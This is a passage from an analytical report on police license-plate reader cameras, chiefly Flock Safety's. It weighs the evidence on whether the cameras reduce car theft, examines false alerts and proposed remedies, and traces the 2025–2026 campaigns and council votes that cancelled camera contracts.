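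Several police departments credit the cameras with better results. CBS News found that Sacramento police solved a higher share of car thefts than any other agency it reviewed, and that at least eight in 10 cars stolen there are found. A detective attributed this to the city's 175 police cameras, most of which are attached to plate readers. Hult's *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases* reports that South Dakota police recorded fewer thefts in 2025 than the year before but made more arrests for theft, and that supporters of plate readers in Madison and Sioux Falls gave the technology some of the credit.

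Police in Eugene, Oregon, said they recovered stolen cars 30 per cent faster while they had plate readers. Right Now Oregon (2025) reports that the average recovery time fell from nearly 50 hours in 2024 to 15.3 hours, but that would be a drop of about 69 per cent. The 15.3 hours is probably the time saved, since cutting 15.3 hours from 50 is a drop of about 31 per cent.

None of these departments had a comparison group, and car theft was falling nationally.

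### Whether police would have found the cars anyway

Most recovered stolen cars are found without the help of a plate reader, because the owner finds them or the thief has abandoned or crashed them. Researchers therefore have to compare places with and without the cameras to find out what the cameras add.

Two early experiments used random assignment to test plate readers mounted on patrol cars. In the first, researchers sent officers with the readers to places with a lot of car theft in two neighbouring jurisdictions. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* rates the study as very rigorous and reports that it found no evidence of an effect.

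The other experiment, in Mesa, Arizona, compared plate readers directly with checking plates by hand. For 15 consecutive two-week periods, a squad of four officers made short daily visits to high-crime stretches of road, using readers on some routes and manual checks on others (Koper, Taylor and Woods, 2013, *A randomized test of initial and residual deterrence from directed patrols*). Car thefts fell in the weeks after the manual patrols but not after the reader patrols, as Reason Foundation points out. Drug crime fell after the reader patrols but rose on the manual routes, so it may simply have moved there.

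A city can't learn much from these results about fixed cameras, which watch a road all day. Researchers in Charlotte, North Carolina, studied a large fixed network, and at first it appeared that police solved more car thefts and robberies where there were more cameras. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the cases, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In Atlantic City, shootings, car thefts and property crime fell after the city expanded its network, but the city had launched another crime-fighting programme in the same month.

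The best evidence for fixed cameras is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers who summarised their findings in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine. They compared crime at 216 agencies, before and after the month each switched on its first camera, with crime at about 1,800 other agencies of similar size (Reason Foundation gives 3,108). This helps to separate the cameras' effect from national trends, which should affect both groups.

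In the year after the cameras went live, car theft fell by about 11 per cent relative to the other agencies. In a town with 200 car thefts a year, that would mean about 22 fewer. Other property crime did not fall as much, so a general drop in crime is a less likely explanation.

Police also solved about 16 per cent more car thefts by arrest, though from a very low base. Nationally, police made an arrest in 8.2 per cent of car thefts in 2023, and a 16 per cent rise would bring that to about 9.5 per cent. The increase in solved thefts began a few months before the cameras were introduced, so the cameras can't explain all of it.

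The cameras had no detectable effect on the share of stolen cars that police recovered, though police found the cars they did recover about six hours sooner. The clearest benefit was a drop in thefts, perhaps because driving a stolen car past a camera had become riskier. Supporters, however, mostly praise the cameras for finding cars after a theft.

The 11 per cent estimate is credible but may be too high. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft, and extra patrols or detectives could account for some of the decline. Flock supplied the installation dates and says it neither paid for the research nor influenced the results.

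According to Flock Safety, the effect was concentrated in places that already had the most car theft. A quiet suburb, where a higher share of alerts is probably false, might therefore gain very little.

The study compared having cameras with not having them, so it can't show whether a city would do better to spend the same money on detectives. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* and concluded that the effect depends heavily on how a department uses the readers. They argued that police would need much better systems for targeting and tracking their work before anyone could judge whether the technology is worth its cost. The claim that cameras work better than the alternatives is therefore largely untested. When researchers tested it in Mesa, manual checks did better at reducing car theft.

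### Flock's own numbers

Flock makes much larger claims than the independent research supports. Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* credits the company's technology with helping to solve 700,000 crimes a year, or 10 per cent of all reported crime in the United States. Langley now says the figure is more than a million a year.

The 10 per cent figure comes from a survey of Flock's customers between April and June 2023, which the company combined with FBI crime data. Flock employees did the study and two academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he "would have done things much differently", according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

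Flock also claims, from the same research, that one more camera per officer goes with a 9.1 per cent increase in the share of crimes solved. For a department of 100 officers, that means 100 more cameras. The link is only a correlation, and a department that can afford 100 more cameras may have other advantages. In Atlanta, where Flock has its headquarters, the number of cameras grew eightfold, but the share of crimes police solved did not meaningfully improve between 2021 and 2025, according to Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes*. This counts against Flock's claim but doesn't prove that the cameras had no effect, since Atlanta's record might have been worse without them.

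In a more recent survey by Flock Safety, 42 per cent of 330 agencies said Flock was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. But "involved" can mean anything from an alert that found the car to a search that only confirmed what a detective already knew. Mourtgos and Adams' result is hard to reconcile with a large effect on recoveries. If cameras were responsible for half of recoveries, the share of stolen cars recovered should have risen noticeably, unless police would have found most of the same cars anyway.

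Flock Safety (2025) also linked its cameras to an 11 per cent improvement in the rate at which Oakland police solved violent crimes. The city had introduced them together with the California Highway Patrol, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the cameras.

### Oak Park's missing evidence

In 2025, the citizens' committee that oversees police in Oak Park, Illinois, wrote that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that Flock's cameras had played a meaningful role in any of the village's crime investigations. Critics often quote this, but the committee lacked evidence because police had refused its repeated requests for examples of successful investigations, Wednesday Journal reported. Police had searched the stored images in connection with 48 incidents in the period under review, and the committee could not tell whether any of those searches had helped.

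The committee was writing about investigations rather than live alerts. The alerts led to four arrests and the recovery of two guns in the same period. When most of the committee recommended in June 2024 that the cameras be removed, a dissenting memo published by the Village of Oak Park cited 12 arrests and three guns, and raised the question of what might have happened without them. It argued that nobody can measure the crimes that cameras deter. That is true of a village with eight cameras, but Mourtgos and Adams could estimate the effect on car theft across 216 agencies.

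Barnhart had counted 15 mistaken stops in Oak Park by April 2024. If the 12 arrests cover about the same period, mistaken stops slightly outnumbered arrests. Residents could reasonably disagree about whether the arrests justified the mistaken stops. The police had the best chance to settle the question, but they weakened their case by withholding their results.

Elsewhere, police point to individual successes. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Langley described a crime against a child in Ohio that police couldn't solve until they used Flock to find the suspect. Lehman has compiled a database of cases in which plate readers helped. A study of car theft wouldn't measure this benefit, and finding one abducted child could matter more than recovering many cars. But a list of successes doesn't show how many of those cases police would have solved without the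 cameras.

### How to prevent the errors

The defenders' argument is strongest on correction, since many of the known mistakes had simple causes.

| Remedy | Errors it would prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full-plate matching, except for entries marked as partial | Loose matches, as in Plymouth | An entry with missing characters would no longer find the wanted car |
| Confirmation of the state and plate type | Matches with another state's plate, as in Aurora, or a temporary one, as in Sedgwick County | The camera can also misread the state or type |
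| Automatic expiry of entries | Stale records that outlast the limit | Police could lose track of a stolen car if nobody renews the entry |
| Supervisor approval | Plates listed by mistake; arrests on weak evidence, as in San Diego | Delay, and a supervisor who approves everything |
| Published error counts | None directly, but they show which errors are common | Staff have to record every outcome |

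Under full-plate matching, the incomplete entry 34 DTM would have matched neither Joel Feder's plate, 34 10 DTM, nor the lost plate, 34 03 DTM. Marking the entry as partial would have let the cameras still detect the lost plate while warning officers to expect other matches.

Langley says that Flock already checks both the plate number and the issuing state against the hot list before it sends an alert. This would prevent another stop like the one in Aurora if the camera reads the state correctly. He doesn't mention checking the plate type or the vehicle. In Gunnison, the stolen plate belonged to a trailer, but the officer was following a car. A warning on his phone about the mismatch might have made him reconsider. The system should still send such alerts, because thieves do put stolen plates on other vehicles.

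Flock also withholds an alert if its software is unsure of even one character. Langley gave the example of a plate on which the software is 99 per cent sure of every letter except the last, and 80 per cent sure of that one. When Feder asked what the minimum confidence was, Langley said the number didn't matter much. But a city needs it to judge the trade-off between false alerts and missed cars.

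None of this helps with a stale record. Flock makes police choose an expiry date, such as seven, 30 or 90 days, for entries on their own local lists. Langley wants the FBI to do the same with NCIC, with a maximum of a week or a month unless the agency confirms that it still wants the car. Police would probably lose few recoveries this way, because stolen cars that they don't find quickly often never turn up. But an expiry date wouldn't protect an owner who collects a recovered car on the second day and drives it home past a camera, unless somebody had already cleared the entry.

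Langley also proposed a way for one police force to challenge another's entry. If Plymouth police found that a car wasn't stolen, they could ask for the entry to be deleted. Los Angeles would have perhaps a day or a week to object, and if it didn't, the entry would be deleted. That would have spared other drivers of Jaguar Land Rover's cars, though a busy department might lose a valid entry by failing to answer. For now, police can only suppress an entry locally, so Minneapolis would still have received the alert even if Plymouth had suppressed it.

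Supervisor approval is most useful when there is time for it. A supervisor could check a plate against the original report before an officer adds it to a hot list, which might have prevented the repeated stops in Colorado. Before an arrest, a supervisor could also check whether the suspected movements were possible. In San Diego, a car would have had to travel five miles in 23 seconds. Approval would help less with a live alert, because the car may be gone before the supervisor responds.

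A city could use published error counts to see which of these remedies it needs. More than 1,500 agencies have a public Flock page that shows their policy, retention period, sharing partners and searches. Adding counts of alerts, misreads, stale records and mistaken stops to these pages would give a city more useful information than Flock's national figure of fewer than nine reported errors per million alerts.

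### What Flock changed in August 2026

Flock announced new rules on August 13, 2026, after The Washington Post documented nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of misusing the system. "I'm sorry the system has failed you," Langley said (Feder, 2026, *Flock Admits Failures That Put Innocent People at Risk*). The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days* reported that he had resisted requiring officers to give a case number for every search, and now admitted that "we got this one wrong."

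By the end of 2026, officers will have to enter a case code for each search. They can skip it in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for an administrator to review. Every police customer must also use Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual searches, and Flock will automatically lock out users whose activity looks abnormal. Flock made multi-factor login compulsory at the start of August.

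The new seven-day default for keeping plate reads is only a recommendation, and existing customers keep their current retention periods. In July, Langley told The Drive that cutting retention from 30 days to 14 would reduce the number of crimes solved by 30 per cent, or about 300,000 a year. In August, he defended seven days by pointing out that most searches without a full plate happen within a week. Letting detectives save data for a particular case may prevent some of that loss, but he did not explain what would happen to the other cases.

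These changes could make it harder for an officer to stalk someone, but they do almost nothing about false alerts. In the announcement, Flock mentions Feder's stop, describes how the software works and says that "an alert is a lead, not a conclusion". Langley is right that officers should confirm alerts, but the alert for Feder's car had passed Flock's automatic checks, and the company announced no change to the partial matching that produced it. Feder accused Langley of shifting responsibility to the police.

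Most critics also concentrated on searches. The ACLU said nobody independent had tested Audit Assistance, so the arrests of some officers couldn't show whether it catches 95 per cent of abusers or 5 per cent. It also doubted that case codes would work, because officers had typed "hehehe" to get past an earlier requirement to give a reason. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice (2026) called the package "window dressing" and said the people responsible for audits in Norfolk were too short-staffed to review searches properly. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) objected to letting companies decide how much privacy people deserve.

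Max Isaacs of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, welcomed the case-number rule but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "completely backward" to rely on one company for safeguards that the law should require everywhere. Langley partly agrees, saying he had hoped state and local lawmakers would make Flock's optional safeguards compulsory and that he acted because they hadn't.

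### State laws and outside audits

Some states have begun to regulate alerts without removing the cameras. Washington enacted its first comprehensive law on plate readers on March 30, 2026. It limits them to purposes such as investigating felonies and finding stolen cars or missing people, and lets police keep the data for 21 days, according to the American Immigration Council and IRIS. According to the Association of Washington Cities' (2026) summary of the bill, an alert alone is not enough for reasonable suspicion, so an officer must first confirm the plate by eye or find independent grounds for the stop. Checking the plate would prevent many stops based on misreads, but not those based on outdated records.

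Virginia's 2025 law also sets a 21-day limit and restricts alerts to matters such as stolen vehicles, missing people and outstanding warrants. Police must follow a separate provision of the Code of Virginia when they stop a car because of an alert.

Montana and New Hampshire require police to update their hot lists daily and to confirm the plate, according to the Policing Project's *Model ALPR Statute*. For alerts about a person, such as a car owner with an arrest warrant, the model statute adds that officers should make a reasonable effort to see whether the driver matches the owner's description before they act, except in an emergency.

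An Arizona bill is weaker because it requires officers to verify an alert in a police database only "if practicable" before acting solely on that alert, according to the text published by the Arizona Legislature. An officer following a moving car could easily argue that verification wasn't practicable.

The Institute for Justice has proposed a different kind of law, which would require a warrant to look up where a car had been more than 24 hours earlier. Reason Foundation supports this approach, partly because it makes an exception for stolen vehicles, the use of the cameras with the best evidence behind it. That exception also means the law wouldn't prevent most false alerts. Nor would it have prevented the arrests in San Diego, because police there were looking at images only minutes old.

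The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General recommended a standard record of every stop that begins with an alert, which would let the city calculate how many of those stops are mistakes. It also called for annual audits of who uses the data, and for a halt to new cameras and contracts until the public had commented and the department had reassessed its suppliers. If the department keeps its plate readers, every supplier should have a formal contract with enforceable rules on security and privacy.

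California's state auditor had already told the department in 2020 to add data safeguards to its supplier contracts, and six years later the inspector general found that some services had no formal agreement at all. The department's policy calls for periodic audits of how officers use the data, but its audit division had issued only one report, in 2022.

That record is a serious problem for the defenders' argument, because a remedy prevents errors only if someone carries it out. In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams propose regular audits by an outside body. They point out that the FBI already audits police forces that use its databases and can cut off their access, but that no such system exists for plate readers. Their main concern is officers who misuse searches, but an outside auditor could also compare a sample of alerts with the photographs and the original police reports.

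## Why residents campaigned against the cameras

Defenders of the cameras propose audits and checks. These would answer residents who fear a mistaken stop and want accurate hot lists and careful officers, but not those who object to police recording everybody's movements, even if every alert were correct.

### Six objections

Recent cases support the fear of a wrongful stop. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), the Institute for Justice's list of misuse, includes two from September 2026. In Lexington, Kentucky, a Flock camera wrongly linked an innocent couple's truck to a case of road rage, and officers turned up at their home that night with their weapons out. In DeKalb County, Georgia, police twice stopped a driver after cameras wrongly flagged the driver's new car over its insurance. Better matching, expiry dates and proper verification would prevent many such mistakes.

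Those remedies would not address the stored plate reads of drivers whom nobody suspects. San Jose police search their stored reads more than 100,000 times a year without a warrant, according to EFF (2026). A law could require warrants or quick deletion. EFF supports strict limits like these, but only to reduce the harm until it can get rid of the cameras altogether.

Many people worry that camera data will be used for immigration enforcement. In Columbus, Ohio, a police audit found up to 15,577 searches of the city's network that may have been about immigration, and the mayor ordered police to stop sharing the data statewide, according to WYSU's *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (2026). Limiting data sharing is the obvious remedy for this concern.

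A local officer could still look up someone he knows. The Institute for Justice reports that an officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony counts over his use of Flock, which allegedly included 10,000 or more searches aimed at a former girlfriend and her acquaintances. Case numbers and independent audits are meant to catch this kind of misuse.

Outsiders can also break into camera accounts. A security firm found that hackers had stolen passwords and data from at least 35 Flock customer accounts, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Stronger logins and storing less data help reduce this risk.

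The final objection is cost. El Cerrito, California, will save $315,000 over three years by not renewing its contract, according to the ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*. A lower price or better evidence of results might satisfy people who object only to the cost.

Only removing the cameras deals with all six objections, at least for a city's own cameras. That probably helped the campaigns, because people who would have disagreed over the wording of a data policy could all support ending the contract.

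Removing the cameras also means a council does not have to trust anyone else with the data. In Oxford, Ohio, a review commission recommended keeping the cameras with more safeguards. One proposal would have cut the number of departments able to see the city's data from 2,215 to those in the surrounding counties. WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026) reports that residents still doubted how far they could trust the neighbouring departments, and the council cancelled the contract.

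### How often officials blamed a false alert

In August 2026, the Institute for Justice (2026) published a database of local governments that had cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them lapse since the start of 2025. It had 284 entries by October 22, most with a one-line reason. It leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier.

The table groups the entries by the reason in that line. An entry that combines a general complaint with a more specific one, such as "community backlash, loss of funding" in Scarsdale, New York, counts under the specific one.

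| Stated reason | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False hit or false arrest | 2 | 1% |
| Access by immigration or other federal agencies | 6 | 2% |
| Misuse by officers | about 10 | 4% |
| Cost, lost funding or limited usefulness | 28 | 10% |
| No reason given | about 68 | 24% |
| Other, mostly privacy, data sharing, lost trust or public opposition | about 170 | 60% |

The two entries about false alerts are Farmington, Arkansas, and Cumberland, Rhode Island. Police in Farmington recommended cancelling partly because of a false hit and partly because cameras pointed at private property. Cumberland's council voted 6 to 1 to end its contract after someone filed a false-arrest lawsuit connected with the town's system.

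The totals are approximate because two places, Newburgh and Newport, appear twice, and some entries could fit in another row. The summaries can also be imprecise. The Institute records that Clawson, Michigan, voted to cancel over data sharing, but Michigan News Source reports that the council tied 3 to 3 on whether to renew. Correcting such problems would not add many cases to the two entries about false alerts, and the Institute has no obvious motive to hide false alerts, since it collects those cases too.

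The bigger difficulty is that many entries give only vague reasons, such as that residents "raised concerns" or that the town faced a backlash. Those concerns could have included mistaken stops. Reidsville, North Carolina, is a possible case. The Institute's misuse database lists an error there in August 2026, and the police department gave up its cameras in September "after residents spoke out".

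The list also omits at least one important place, Plymouth, Minnesota, where police stopped Joel Feder in June. The city voted to cancel its contract in September, according to the ACLU, and the stop probably played a part in that vote.

The case of Oak Park, Illinois, suggests the opposite. Few places had better evidence of wrongful stops, but the village kept its cameras for another 14 months after 15 mistaken stops and the oversight committee's call for removal in June 2024. The Institute attributes the cancellation in August 2025 to a state investigation into data sharing.

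### Whether armed stops changed public opinion

Official reasons may leave out what first made people angry. A resident upset by a video of a family held at gunpoint might well talk about privacy at a council meeting. City Journal's *Police Tech's PR Problem* argues that even a few news stories can turn people against a technology they had barely noticed.

The Institute attributes the cancellation in Santa Cruz, California, to privacy and data sharing. But councilwoman Susie O'Hara said an immigration agent's fatal shooting of Renee Good in Minneapolis had made the decision clear to her, Common Dreams reported. The council voted less than a week after the shooting. The database therefore understates the influence of immigration enforcement, and it could understate the influence of false alerts in the same way.

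Campaigners used false alerts to make their case. The ACLU's campaign page gives four examples of how police have used or abused plate readers. Two are Brittney Gilliam's stop in Aurora and the false accusation against Chrisanna Elser near Denver. Of the other two, one involves immigration agents and the other involves Kansas police who pursued a man over a critical newspaper article.

In a YouGov survey of 20,000 people, 46 per cent opposed Flock's cameras in their communities and 38 per cent supported them, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*. A majority had supported them the year before.

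That drop can't be attributed to armed stops, because over the same period immigration enforcement escalated and newspapers reported on officers who had stalked former partners. More than two-thirds of the cancellations in the Institute's database date from August 2026 or later, after both Feder's story in July and The Washington Post's investigation of police misuse at the beginning of August.

Surveillance concerns ranked highest in *What the Flock?* (2026), a poll by the progressive polling group Navigator Research that asked people to choose their top three concerns from a list of eight. A third chose the collection of information about people not suspected of a crime, a third chose collection without consent, and 32 per cent chose government tracking of where people go every day. Among Black and Hispanic respondents, the most common concern was hackers or other unauthorised users, at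 38 per cent. Navigator's summary also discusses stalking and immigration, but doesn't mention mistaken stops.

The closest thing to an experiment is a survey of 1,435 adults by the National Policing Institute, a research organisation. The institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports that accurate but one-sided messages shifted people's policy preferences by only 3.0 points in one direction and 4.4 in the other. This is some evidence against the idea that one shocking story changes many minds. But reading a message in a survey is a weak substitute for seeing body-camera video of a child on the ground, and months of such coverage might have a larger effect.

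None of these polls measures the effect of mistaken stops separately. Mistaken stops most likely added to distrust that came mainly from the tracking itself and concern about who could search the data. A pollster could test this by asking opponents which stories they had seen, or by comparing opinion in one town before and after a widely reported stop.

### How the campaigns worked

Plate readers are easy to overlook, so campaigners often began by showing people where they were. DeFlock, a volunteer project whose name local groups have adopted, maps the readers. A resident can use such a map to count the cameras between home and work. The ACLU's Iowa affiliate mapped the state's cameras and published the map with a guide for local activists.

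Public-records requests showed who was using the data. Flock's system logs searches, and in many states anyone can ask a police department for the logs. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's request revealed that more than 400 agencies had accessed the city's system, though only 83 were authorised to. In Denver, the logs showed more than 1,400 searches on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement since June 2024. The ACLU filed 94 requests with police departments in Connecticut alone.

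These records were powerful because officials often didn't know what they contained. A log from its own police department was much harder for a council to dismiss than a general warning about surveillance, particularly if the chief had said that nobody outside had access.

In Scarsdale, more than 450 residents signed a petition against the village's camera contract, King (2025) reported for the Institute for Justice, which became involved after two residents contacted it. When the village cancelled the contract, the Institute credited grassroots activism. Its own database also records that the village had lost funding for the cameras, so the petition may not have been the only reason for the cancellation.

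Campaigners also targeted the cameras' funding. A county board often can't order an elected sheriff to switch off cameras, but it can refuse to pay for them, as the board in Dane County, Wisconsin, did by 32 votes to 1. Many contracts renew automatically, so opponents had to act before the renewal date.

The ACLU and the Institute for Justice had different goals. The Institute wants police to get a warrant before searching stored license plate reads. An ACLU lawyer told a Senate subcommittee in September that banning the cameras would be the best protection. This difference hardly mattered in most towns, because both groups could support cancelling a contract that didn't require warrants.

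The campaigns did not always succeed. The ACLU helped organise a public meeting in Athens County, Ohio, but the county renewed its contract. In Cleveland, the "Flock No CLE" campaign told officials to stop making decisions about residents' safety without listening to them, according to Axios' *Council committee declines to renew Flock contract* (2026). The full council later extended the contract for six months.

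### The Lansing campaign

Campaigners in Lansing, Michigan, used most of these methods at a single meeting. On August 24, 2026, more than 100 people filled the council chamber to support a resolution against the city's Flock cameras. A local group, DeFlock Lansing, had organised most of them. They wore black and pointed mock cameras at the council, according to *DeFlock Lansing coalition wins vote on removing police spy cameras* (Newman, 2026), a sympathetic account on the left-wing site People's World.

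More than 50 residents spoke against the cameras, and over 30 others had emailed the council. The only speaker who defended the cameras no longer lived in Lansing. Opponents talked about officers stalking former partners, police tracking protesters, how easily the cameras could be hacked, and how little evidence there was that the technology solved crimes. Mistaken stops are not among the main fears that Newman describes. Lansing City Pulse's *Lansing moves to de-Flock* reported that several speakers said they would run for office if the council rejected the resolution.

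The police chief, Rob Backus, listed more than half a dozen crimes, some of them violent, that he said the cameras had helped solve. He also assured the council that no outside agency could see the city's data.

Ryan Kost, the councilman who had introduced the resolution, brought public records. A 2025 document from police in Pittsboro, North Carolina, indicated that they could search Lansing's data. Kost had also requested records of searches involving his own plate and found a 2025 hit from Johnson County, Kansas. Backus replied that Lansing had opted out of sharing in 2024. When another member asked for the exact date, Backus said the city had opted out in "stages".

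The records don't prove that anyone misused Lansing's data. A setting in Pittsboro's system might have been out of date, and Newman doesn't explain where the camera that recorded Kost's plate was. But Backus had given an absolute assurance and couldn't explain evidence that seemed to contradict it. Kost also argued more broadly that somebody eventually breaks every policy, and no promise from the chief could have answered that objection.

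Deyanira Nevarez Martinez, also on the council, asked about the location of the cameras, which she said were disproportionately in communities of colour. Backus said police had chosen the busiest roads.

The council passed the resolution by 7 votes to 1. The resolution asked the city to end its Flock contracts and to sign no new contracts for such cameras until it had consulted the public, assessed the effect on privacy and written clear rules. Adam Hussain voted for it although he was uneasy about taking a tool away from the police. The council president, Peter Spadafore, voted against it, saying the proposal was rushed and its consequences unclear.

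Newman's headline says the coalition won a vote "on removing police spy cameras", but *Lansing City Council asks mayor, police to end use of Flock cameras* (Roth, 2026) described the resolution as a non-binding request. A campaign could therefore fill the chamber and win almost every vote but still need to persuade the mayor. *Lansing City Council to consider ban on existing Flock cameras* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that two months later the administration had done nothing and the council was considering an outright ban. In St. Paul, Minnesota, by contrast, the mayor and police chief announced the removal of the city's two cameras on the day the council passed a similar resolution (MPR News, *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras*, 2026).

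### Opposition from left and right

Many speakers in Lansing connected the cameras with President Trump, but conservatives opposed them too. In Congress, Jesús García, an Illinois Democrat, and Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed denying federal highway money to states and cities that used plate readers for anything except tolls. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, said he would welcome a bipartisan ban, according to NPR's *Flock cameras draw opposition from across the political spectrum* (2026).

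Calvin Callahan, a Republican legislator in Wisconsin, once sponsored a bill to fund Flock cameras. He now plans a hearing on them, and his concerns include "mistaken stops", misuse and access to data, Styf (2026) reported in *Poll*. Trump, by contrast, says he likes the cameras, according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*.

NPR wrote that Republicans and Democrats increasingly agree in wanting the cameras removed, but this is truer of politicians than of voters. Gallup found that 55 per cent of adults opposed police camera networks that track vehicles and 44 per cent favoured them, although Republicans and people over 65 were generally in favour (*Most Americans oppose police use of license plate reader networks, Gallup finds*, 2026). Navigator found that 55 per cent of Republicans were concerned about Flock cameras, though some may still want to keep them.

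Gallup also tested whether people were reacting to the company. When it named Flock in the question, opposition rose from 55 to 59 per cent overall, and from 59 to 68 per cent among independents. Flock's reputation evidently added to the opposition, but most people opposed the networks even when Flock wasn't named, so switching to another supplier would not satisfy them.

Poll results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Marquette pollsters told Wisconsin voters that Flock's 120,000 cameras let police track vehicles' movements, and 63 per cent then called the cameras an unacceptable violation of privacy. In August, CivicScience asked whether people supported plate readers and found 43 per cent in favour and 36 per cent against.

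### The people who wanted to keep them

The crowd in Lansing opposed the cameras by more than 50 to one, which is far from what any poll has found. People who are angry about surveillance have much more reason to spend three hours at a council meeting than people who like the cameras or got a stolen car back. In Clawson, many of the opponents who spoke at meetings came from outside the town, according to Michigan News Source. After the tied vote, a school police officer who had spoken for the cameras walked to the podium and dropped her badge.

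Police chiefs in Michigan argue that the cameras help to solve rapes and murders and make up for a shortage of officers. According to CBS News, Scott Underwood, the chief in Waterford Township, told local officials, "We do not spy on residents." Without the cameras, a department that is short of staff may leave some roads unwatched.

Some people who voted to remove the cameras accepted part of this argument. KNAU's *Flagstaff City Council ends automated license plate camera program* (2025) reported that Mayor Becky Daggett of Flagstaff, Arizona, called the cameras a useful police tool and spoke of what victims of crime deserve. The council voted unanimously to end the programme.

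Cleveland's council voted 9 to 6 to keep the cameras, with East Side members largely in favour and West Side members against. "We cannot have the license plate readers go dark," said Michael Polensek, whose ward includes the Collinwood neighbourhood, according to WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026).

The National Policing Institute's survey suggests that many opponents of plate readers would accept a restricted system. According to Police1's *Survey* (2026), 54.4 per cent opposed police use of the readers in their community, but nearly 60 per cent would keep existing programmes. Even if every supporter and every undecided person wanted to keep the programmes, roughly a quarter of opponents must have wanted to keep them too.

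Their answers depended heavily on the cameras' purpose. Finding missing or abducted children was acceptable to 88.3 per cent, but monitoring protests was acceptable to only 17.7 per cent. Asked what would most raise their confidence, 41.8 per cent chose independent audits, and 57.5 per cent said their support would increase if their police adopted the safeguards they had picked. A department that published its errors and let outsiders check its searches might win such people back, but residents who object to the recording itself would still want the cameras taken down.

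## The votes and orders that removed cameras

A city council, mayor, police chief or sheriff may have the power to end a camera programme, as may a county board that controls the budget or a state agency that owns the roadside. Their decisions differ in how soon the cameras stop operating and whether they can easily be brought back.

### Five ways to end a camera programme

The first four forms in this table follow the labels in the Institute for Justice's cancellation database, with the number of entries under each.

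| Form | What happens | Example | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | A local government ends a contract that still has time to run | Mountain View, California | 199 |
| Non-renewal | The contract expires and nobody extends it | Bloomington, Indiana | 56 |
| Defunding | Whoever controls the budget stops paying | Lafayette, Colorado | 14 |
| Cancellation before installation | The government backs out before the cameras are in use | Hartford, Kentucky | 15 |
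| State order | A state withdraws its permission or its money | Florida | No separate label |

Mountain View's police chief switched off the city's 30 cameras on February 2, 2026, after an audit by his department. Three weeks later, the council voted unanimously to terminate the contract, the City of Mountain View announced. Bloomington's agreement with Flock expired on March 5, and the city decided not to renew it after a months-long evaluation, according to the City of Bloomington (2026).

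Non-renewal can take months to take effect. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced in October 2026 that the city would not renew its contract, which runs until July 2027. Manitowoc, Wisconsin, also has a contract that ends in 2027, but its mayor had all the cameras deactivated immediately. Both cases count as non-renewals.

The split between the first two forms is approximate. The Institute classes Erlanger, Kentucky, as an early termination, although it also records that the council voted "to not renew" the contract.

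Unlike a cancellation, a pause leaves the contract in place, and officials can switch the cameras back on. On August 13, 2025, a majority of the council in Sedona, Arizona, agreed to shut the system off indefinitely, according to Red Rock News' *Council directs Sedona Police Department on license plate readers*. That did not meet the Institute's definition of a cancellation, which excludes pauses and changes of supplier. Sedona met it the following month, when the city ended the contract and banned plate readers.

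A city that changes suppliers still has plate readers. South Pasadena, California, let one of its two Flock contracts end, which stopped 14 cameras while officials looked for another company. LAist reported that 13 more kept working under the second contract.

### From 21 cancellations to 284

Nearly all of the Institute's 284 entries concern Flock, and more than three-fifths date from August and September 2026.

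| Period | Entries | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 | One every 17 days |
| January to July 2026 | 58 | One every four days |
| August 2026 | 86 | Nearly three a day |
| September 2026 | 89 | Three a day |
| October 1–22, 2026 | 30 | Between one and two a day |

Austin, Texas, was one of the early cities to cancel, letting its contract expire in June 2025 after opposition during a trial. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reported that by February 2026, residents of various cities were asking their leaders to drop the cameras because they feared mass surveillance and federal deportations. In August, Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) also named suspected police misuse as a cause of the backlash.

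Another count shows a similar jump. TechSpot reported that Secure Justice, the privacy group Brian Hofer runs, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026. The August figure was four times July's. The Institute's entries also rose almost fourfold, from 22 to 86. The totals are harder to compare because Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* goes back further and includes suspensions and pauses.

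Some of the growth came from officials following their neighbours. Five police agencies around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, jointly announced that they were ending their contracts after learning that their data had gone out of state, and each has its own entry. Richmond's mayor said the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Detectives need cameras in more than one town to follow a car across a region, so each cancellation makes the system slightly less useful to the customers still paying for it.

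A few cancellations had little to do with debate. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew the county's contract after thieves took half its cameras. Oshkosh, Wisconsin, approved a contract and unanimously rescinded it the next day.

October's slower pace may be partly due to a delay in recording. The total also leaves out later decisions, including those in League City and San Diego in November. Each government counts once, so El Paso, with 150 cameras, has the same weight as St. Paul, with two.

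Most of Flock's customers have stayed with the company. Flock said in 2025 that it had contracts with more than 4,000 communities, and 284 is about 7 per cent of 4,000.

### The decisions with a link to false alerts

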